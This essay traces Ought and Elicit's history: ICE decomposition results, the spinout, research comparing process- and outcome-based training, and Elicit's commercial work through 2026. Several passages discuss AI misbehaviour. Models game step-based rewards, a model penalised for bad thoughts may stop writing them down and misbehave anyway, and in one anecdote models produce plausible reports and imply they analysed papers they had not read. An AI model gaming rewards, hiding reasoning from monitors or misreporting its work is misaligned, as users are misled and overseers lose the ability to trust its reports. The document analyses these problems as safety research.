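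The error rate bears directly on whether Elicit improved reasoning. Most of Ought's other figures from April 2022 measured popularity. Over 1,500 people used Elicit each month, 60% of them had also used it in an earlier month, and more than 150 used it on over five days a month. In a February survey, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit went away, above the 40% that technology companies aim for. These are good numbers for a young product, but the respondents had already chosen to use Elicit. A tool that saved time by producing plausible but wrong summaries could also score this well. Respondents rated Elicit's usefulness at 7.8 out of 10 for finding papers, 7.1 for defining research questions, and lower for everything else. These ratings come closer to measuring whether Elicit improved research, but they are still users' opinions.

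Popularity could even coincide with worse research. Byun and Stuhlmüller feared that language models might become good at producing text before becoming good at evaluating evidence. Academics under pressure to publish might then use them to write poor papers faster, putting more careful colleagues at a disadvantage.

Ought had better tests in mind, including a randomised trial of Elicit and a study of whether people with different levels of expertise could use it to write systematic reviews indistinguishable from those of experts. By August 2022 about 10,000 people were using Elicit each month, and users said it saved them one or two hours a week. But jungofthewon said only that Ought would probably do a more formal evaluation "at some point". Ought therefore had little evidence on its first criterion of success, which was more good reasoning in the world.

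### Finding the step that fails

Ought had more results to report on its second criterion, a scalable system built from steps that people can understand. *Factored Cognition* lists two resources from September 2022 that helped other developers build such systems. The Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) is a free software library for writing and debugging programs that combine many language-model queries. The Factored Cognition Primer teaches readers to write these programs. It starts with the simplest possible program and moves on to programs that answer questions about short texts. It also covers basic versions of amplification and of debate, in which models argue against each other.

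ICE records the text that goes into and comes out of every step, and displays the steps as a tree. A developer who sees a wrong final answer can follow the tree down to the step that caused it, even if the program made thousands of queries. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described how Ought used ICE to improve Elicit:

1. Split the task as little as possible, for example into finding the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answering from it.
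2. Run the program on papers for which people have already written correct answers.
3. Compare the program's answers with the correct ones.
4. Trace each mistake to a step. If the program describes a placebo wrongly, it may have picked the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.
5. Improve that step, by splitting it further, giving it more text or rewording the instructions, then return to step 2.

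Some evidence suggested that explicit sub-questions would help. Reppert and colleagues cited a 2022 finding that when language models answered every part of a compound question correctly, they still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Having the models write out and answer follow-up questions reduced this share.

The team tried the method on three tasks. The first was to determine whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. The second was to identify the experiments in a paper and the groups of participants in each, and report how well each group kept to its treatment. The third was to answer questions about language processing papers from a dataset called QASPER. The baseline was Elicit's existing method, which picked a single paragraph and answered from it.

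| Task | Test items | Elicit's existing method | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo: was there one? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Placebo: what was it? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Trials: name the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Trials: name the arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Trials: report adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The old method had missed the placebo in 14 trials, each time because it failed to pick the paragraph that most clearly mentioned one. The researchers wrote two new procedures and combined their verdicts. The first copied their reasoning by listing the arms, checking whether any looked like a placebo, and assessing whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The second ran the model on every paragraph separately and pooled the answers. ICE's records showed that nearly all the improvement came from the second procedure. In the first,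 whenever the model identified a likely placebo, it also answered that participants might see through it, so the verdict was always "unclear". This result supports using ICE, since the final score alone would have hidden the failure, but it gives less support to copying how experts think.

A much simpler program searched each paper for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". It classified 94% of the trials correctly, only two trials fewer than the refined version, but got just 10% of the descriptions right. Putting as much of the paper as possible into a single prompt scored 69% on classification and 30% on description. With only 20 descriptions to judge, the gap between 30% and 65% could still be chance (p = 0.06).

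On adherence, most of the old method's mistakes were failures to find information that was in the paper, and all of these failures came from picking the wrong paragraph. Fine-tuning a small model to find the right passages helped a lot, but it required training data and made the step harder to interpret. Another solution, which needed no extra training, was to measure the probability GPT-3 assigned to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" for each paragraph, and keep the paragraphs where it was low. The researchers also put a few expert answers into the prompt, which showed the model how much detail to include.

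These two changes raised the adherence score from 53% to 70%, but a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, because the papers contained no information on adherence for 79 of the 135 arms. The refined version also reported adherence in 12 cases where the paper gave no information on it, up from six. Better paragraph selection alone had reached 61%, but adding either a step to discard unnecessary paragraphs or a step to fill in missing context lowered the score to 54%.

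The QASPER result is the best evidence that the improvements weren't specific to medical trials. The researchers reused the design from the adherence task, with examples from the new field, and accuracy rose by 31 percentage points.

Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that most of the gains on all three tasks came from helping the model use long papers. The version of GPT-3 they used could handle only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, including its answer, and many papers are longer than that. A model that can read a whole paper at once needs less of this help. The results show that decomposition made a weak model more useful, but not that it would keep its advantage as models improved. Reppert and colleagues expected that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". They also didn't compare their programs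 with a model trained end to end on the same tasks.

The developers could tell whether a change had helped because they had the correct answers throughout. Nobody has them for a thirty-year forecast, the kind of task for which Ought most wanted to supervise the process.

### From grants to investors

Ought had paid for this work with donations. By July 2022 it had received almost $9 million: $5 million from the Future Fund, over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The Future Fund, Ought's largest donor, was financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and stopped making grants when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Ought had already been looking for other income. In August 2022 jungofthewon mentioned an experiment with collecting donations from users, and possible commercial spin-offs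 such as a service for organisations that wanted to run Elicit on their own documents.

On 25 September 2023 Ought announced that Elicit had become a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose besides profit. Ought sold its intellectual property to the company, and most of Ought's staff moved there. Ought's board, made up of Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided on the sale. According to Ought, the board members had no conflicts of interest in the new company, took advice from nonprofit lawyers and used an independent valuation. They thought the best way to pursue Ought's mission was for Elicit to raise money and grow as a company. They also considered the sale financially prudent for the nonprofit because of the value of the equity stake it received in Elicit.

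Elicit raised $9 million in its first round, about as much as Ought had collected in grants by July 2022. The venture fund Fifty Years led the round, and the individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of Novartis. By then, over 200,000 researchers used Elicit each month. A new version could answer questions like "What are all of the effects of creatine?" with a list of findings from many papers.

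Investors expect a return, and the features that earn one may not help anyone learn about alignment. Ought's staff anticipated this problem in the AMA a year earlier, saying they imagined they would have "a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit".

The board answered that Elicit would share Ought's mission. The founders defended the move to a product in a 2024 interview, Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. Byun argued that research has an effect only if somebody builds it into a product, so making the product is more direct. Stuhlmüller said the approach was in many ways unchanged, because they were still building structures that put powerful models to good use. Both are reasons for having a product, but they don't settle what happens when investors want something that conflicts with the mission. The charter allows Elicit's directors to put the public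 purpose ahead of profit, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Elicit announced that its purpose was to "scale up good reasoning using machine learning", which corresponds to Ought's first criterion. The announcement did not mention the second criterion, a system built from understandable steps, although Byun still described Elicit's design that way in the 2024 interview.

Ought continued to exist in name. Its board expected minimal operations for the next few years and said Ought might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. The spinout is the latest entry in Ought's *Updates*.

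## Process against outcome training, and Elicit as a company, 2024–2026

In 2022 Ought called it an open question whether the most powerful AI systems would be trained on process or on outcomes. In an October 2023 post, about two weeks after the spinout, Elicit bet on "a future where process-based systems dominate". The post restored the aim of building from understandable steps, which the spinout announcement had left out. The first experiments favoured process-based training, but developers then mostly chose outcome-based training.

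### Marking the steps in maths problems

Jonathan Uesato, whom Ought had credited with some of its ideas, co-led the first thorough comparison of process and outcome training at DeepMind. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used a 70-billion-parameter language model and a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers had one version of the model write many solutions, then trained it further on those that ended in the right number. They trained another version to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

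At test time, each version generated 96 solutions per problem. The researchers then either took the most common answer or used a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions, to help choose one. Human raters also checked solutions with correct answers for wrong steps.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
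| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then training on step scores | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of training produced similar final answers but different reasoning, and outcome training needed far less human work. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The outcome-trained model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the correct two-day total of 12. The size of the gap in reasoning is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if both raters had to object to a step and 22.8% if one objection was enough.

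Unexpectedly, the scores of the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human judgements of the steps more often (85%) than with the model's own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a good step is easier than working out the answer. They warned that the result may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

OpenAI followed with harder problems and much more data in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers. The step-trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the results, so a solution with nine steps at 99% and one at 20% scores about 18%. Choosing from a large pool of solutions, it picked a correct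 one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions in science and maths, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of label differed. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues cited Ought's 2022 post in arguing that process supervision is also safer, and called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But they had only trained models to choose between solutions, and had not tried to improve the model that wrote them. They called training that model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) a natural next step.

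### Final answers take over

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far reinforcement learning could get by rewarding final answers. A later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. Simple rules checked whether an answer matched the correct one or code ran properly, and whether the output had the right format. This training used no human examples of reasoning.

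R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but its writing was hard to read and mixed several languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek made the next model, R1, more readable by starting its training with thousands of conversational examples and rewarding consistent language. It later added training on human preferences. The model still learned to reason mostly by having its answers checked.

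One reason for preferring final answers was that step scores are easier to game. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a trustworthy answer-checker is hard to fool, although it gives only one score per solution. A reward model that scores steps gives more detailed feedback, but it is itself a trained model and can be biased or gamed. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes using programs to check the steps instead. This objection is a problem for Ought's argument, because Ought had recommended process supervision partly as a defence against gaming.

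Some researchers now use step scores to supplement outcome rewards. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to compare wrong solutions with each other, but keeps the final answer as the main training signal, so a wrong solution can't get much reward for being fluent.

It is less clear whether training on outcomes damages reasoning. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for its final verdict on whether a solution was correct also got better at checking individual steps. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) found that outcome-only training damaged reasoning in a model that had to solve problems itself. The model chose better chess moves, but the error in its estimates of who would win rose by up to 112% and the consistency of its reasoning fell by up to 69%.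 The pattern was similar on maths problems. Training that also checked intermediate claims kept both the answers and the reasoning good.

These results are consistent if a judge has to examine a solution's steps, while a solver can find shortcuts. However, the chess method needs intermediate claims that a program can verify, and a thirty-year policy forecast has few of those.

Elicit's *Against RL*, published ten days after R1 came out, predicted that reinforcement learning "will succeed before it fails", and the method has since succeeded. *Against RL* called it at best an intermediate step toward safe superintelligence, because it needs a lot of data, makes reasoning less transparent and encourages models to game their rewards.

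### Written steps and working parts

None of these experiments tested Ought's full proposal. They supervised steps written by a single network, whereas Ought wanted to build the system from separate components. In the iron supplement example, a single network might write "this trial is biased, so I exclude it" and still let the trial influence its conclusion. In Ought's version, the component that checks for bias removes the trial and the component that writes the answer never receives it, so the exclusion takes effect even if the explanation given for it is dishonest.

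Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model's written steps don't necessarily represent its internal reasoning, except in strictly modular systems. The good results for step labels in maths are therefore weaker evidence for Ought's design than they may seem, and the later success of outcome training doesn't show that the design would fail.

There is also a safety argument against supervising written reasoning. Nathan Labenz, interviewing Elicit's founders in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, pointed out that plans for controlling advanced AI rely heavily on reading what models write while they think. If developers penalise bad thoughts there, a model may learn to stop writing them down and misbehave anyway.

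Stuhlmüller proposed looking at what an agent does as well as what it writes. For example, if an agent has never opened a paper's methods section, a person has reason to doubt any conclusion that depends on the methods. He also wanted outputs to include "certificates" that let someone check the reasoning afterwards. Formal proofs serve this purpose in mathematics, but he thought other fields had little like them.

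### Reports that look right

Ought had predicted that capable systems optimised for a measure would learn to game it. On the podcast, Stuhlmüller gave a mild example. He asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had analysed. He said the models' usual reply was an apology for not having done it. He blamed outcome training. In his view, developers train models to produce reports that look right, and someone who saw only the report wouldn't notice the missing work. This was an informal test of one task by the head of a competing company, and it can't separate the effect of outcome training from other differences between the products. But the failure is close to what Ought had feared from a system trained end to end to write literature reviews.

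### Tasks that nobody can mark

Ought also expected AI to fall behind on work whose results take years to appear. Stuhlmüller saw a similar pattern in spring 2026. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) points out that an AI can test whether a security flaw is real, or compare a copy of a program with the original, but cannot check a strategy this way. It mentions that Claude Mythos, a new model at the time, made things up much less often than its predecessors but was still weak at telling correlation from causation. Stuhlmüller expected the next generation of models to do somewhat better on such tasks, but not radically better. On the podcast he described asking a model how likely a clinical trial was to fail. It might give 30%, then change its answer in response to almost any "have you considered" question, whereas an expert would usually have considered the point already.

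Stuhlmüller noted in the same interview that some questions of fact are also hard to check from the answer alone. If a model reports that no paper refutes a claim, the only evidence for that report is a record of how it searched.

Elicit's *Planning is unsolved* adds that a model can become better at planning its own work without becoming equally good at helping people plan. An agent fixing a program can check its work by running tests, but someone choosing fifteen drug programmes out of eighty has no such test. The piece reports the impressions of someone who sells a product meant to address this problem, and developers have released several stronger models since. Even so, its explanation is more precise than a general claim that AI lacks judgement.

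### What remains of Elicit's process

The rise of models trained on outcomes created a design problem for Elicit. Its older workflow always searched, summarised, screened papers, extracted data and wrote a report, in that order. Agents could do much more varied work but didn't reliably do what people asked. In the spring of 2025 the company began rebuilding Elicit around agents.

Elicit designed a small programming language for its agents. An agent decides how to approach a question and writes a program, such as "screen all these papers, then extract these details from each one". Elicit's software runs the program exactly as written and calls other AI agents to do the individual steps. Byun said that if a customer has 10,000 documents, number 9,999 gets the same treatment as number 5. This solves the problem of an agent claiming to have read 100 papers when it hasn't, but it doesn't guarantee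 that the agent reading document 9,999 understands it.

Elicit's overall structure is therefore still process-based, but its parts increasingly come from outcome training. Ought had argued that small components are safer because less of their knowledge can stay hidden, an advantage that powerful general-purpose models lack. Elicit still trains some models itself, but Stuhlmüller said this was now mainly to keep large jobs efficient. He considered it an open question how much of the solution would come from checking outputs and how much from checking the process.

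### Does safety pay?

In February 2024 Elicit argued that its approach was an "alignment windfall", meaning an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to improve its own finances within 3 to 12 months. An investment that helps with alignment but costs the company money over that period is an "alignment tax".

The argument is that competition pushes companies to avoid taxes and collect windfalls, but they can only collect the windfalls they know about. Start-ups rarely look more than a few months ahead and tend to keep good ideas secret, so somebody has to find windfalls and advertise them. Elicit offered itself as an example because its users stake their reputations on what it tells them. It would therefore earn money by being accurate and transparent, and other companies would copy it out of self-interest.

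Decomposition had mostly helped GPT-3 with papers that were too long for it, a benefit that can disappear as later models read far more at once. The assurance that every document gets the same treatment remained valuable. Stuhlmüller thought AI companies were moving in this direction too, and mentioned a workflow feature from Anthropic, though he said he hadn't followed it closely. If he is right, others are adopting part of the idea, but as a layer on top of their models and not as a way to train them.

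In February 2025 Elicit announced that it had raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, in a round led by Spark Capital and Footwork. It had more than 400,000 users a month, about twice as many as at the spinout, and planned to expand beyond academic research. Elicit now says on its website that over 5 million researchers trust it, but this isn't a monthly figure, so it can't be compared with the earlier ones.

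The expansion took Elicit into the pharmaceutical industry, and by April 2026 it had agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest companies. Stuhlmüller thought the best fit was health economics, where companies estimate whether a drug is worth its price. The work combines clinical studies, economic models and health records, and the result is hard to check. That makes it similar to the problems Ought cared about, and customers will pay for help with it.

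Stuhlmüller was frank about the drawbacks. Health economics is largely about convincing authorities that a drug is worth buying, and Ought had wanted to make AI better at reasoning *relative to* persuasion. He suggested that Elicit could also help the regulators, so that both sides would have to reason better. He acknowledged that the field isn't central to managing the arrival of advanced AI, apart from its relevance to AI-generated biological risks. He also wrote that Elicit can't start with problems that lack "good revenue potential". Ought's staff had expected a for-profit company to have a harder time making good choices, and Elicit did choose its first problems partly for their revenue potential.

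### How well it works

Elicit now publishes the kind of accuracy figures that Ought lacked in 2022. In May 2026 it reported results from 994 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence, with scores of 95% for finding the relevant studies, 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full texts and 96% for extracting data. If the first three figures are the shares of relevant studies kept at each stage, and the errors are independent, about 91% of relevant studies pass all three (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99) and a reviewer would miss roughly one in eleven. That could matter if a missed study is a large trial.

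These are Elicit's measurements of its own product. Cochrane reviews are also a favourable test, because expert teams have already defined the questions and the criteria for including studies. To test harder judgements, Elicit built *BioDecisionBench*, which has 40 tasks drawn from 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences. Elicit's own research agent ranked first on it. That suggests progress on the problems Elicit chose to work on, but an outside group might have chosen different ones.

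### The 2022 case, restated

Stuhlmüller still argues publicly for Elicit in terms of AI risk. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on a talk he gave in October 2025, asks how people's ability to understand and steer the world can grow faster than their ability to change or destroy it. He distinguishes tools that improve everyone's reasoning, such as automatic context notes on social media, from tools that do what no expert can, such as work through an enormous tree of possible futures.

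This is close to Ought's hope for differential capabilities. The 2022 argument about how developers should train powerful systems has become less prominent, although he still warns that reinforcement learning on easily measured goals could have unintended effects. He also asks his audience to consider whether better reasoning tools will appear anyway as AI improves. If so, Elicit's main contribution would be to make them arrive sooner or get people to use them.

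The April 2026 update describes the method more specifically. Elicit tries to make hard-to-verify tasks easier to verify by splitting them up, tracing claims to their sources and checking whether the answers agree with each other. Stuhlmüller thought this was more manageable for checking a finished model than for training one, because a model in training will exploit any weakness in the checks. He had no general method for breaking a whole company strategy into parts that a computer could verify.

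Ought had promised in 2022 to focus on safety research and researchers. The 2026 plan is to prove Elicit's worth in health economics, then expand into policy, government and other industries, and to gain influence at leading AI companies. It doesn't mention safety researchers as customers. Elicit is now meant to lower AI risk mainly by helping large institutions make better decisions. Stuhlmüller's median guess for when AI companies would sooner give up all their human researchers than all their AIs was around 2030, which left about four years to carry out the plan.
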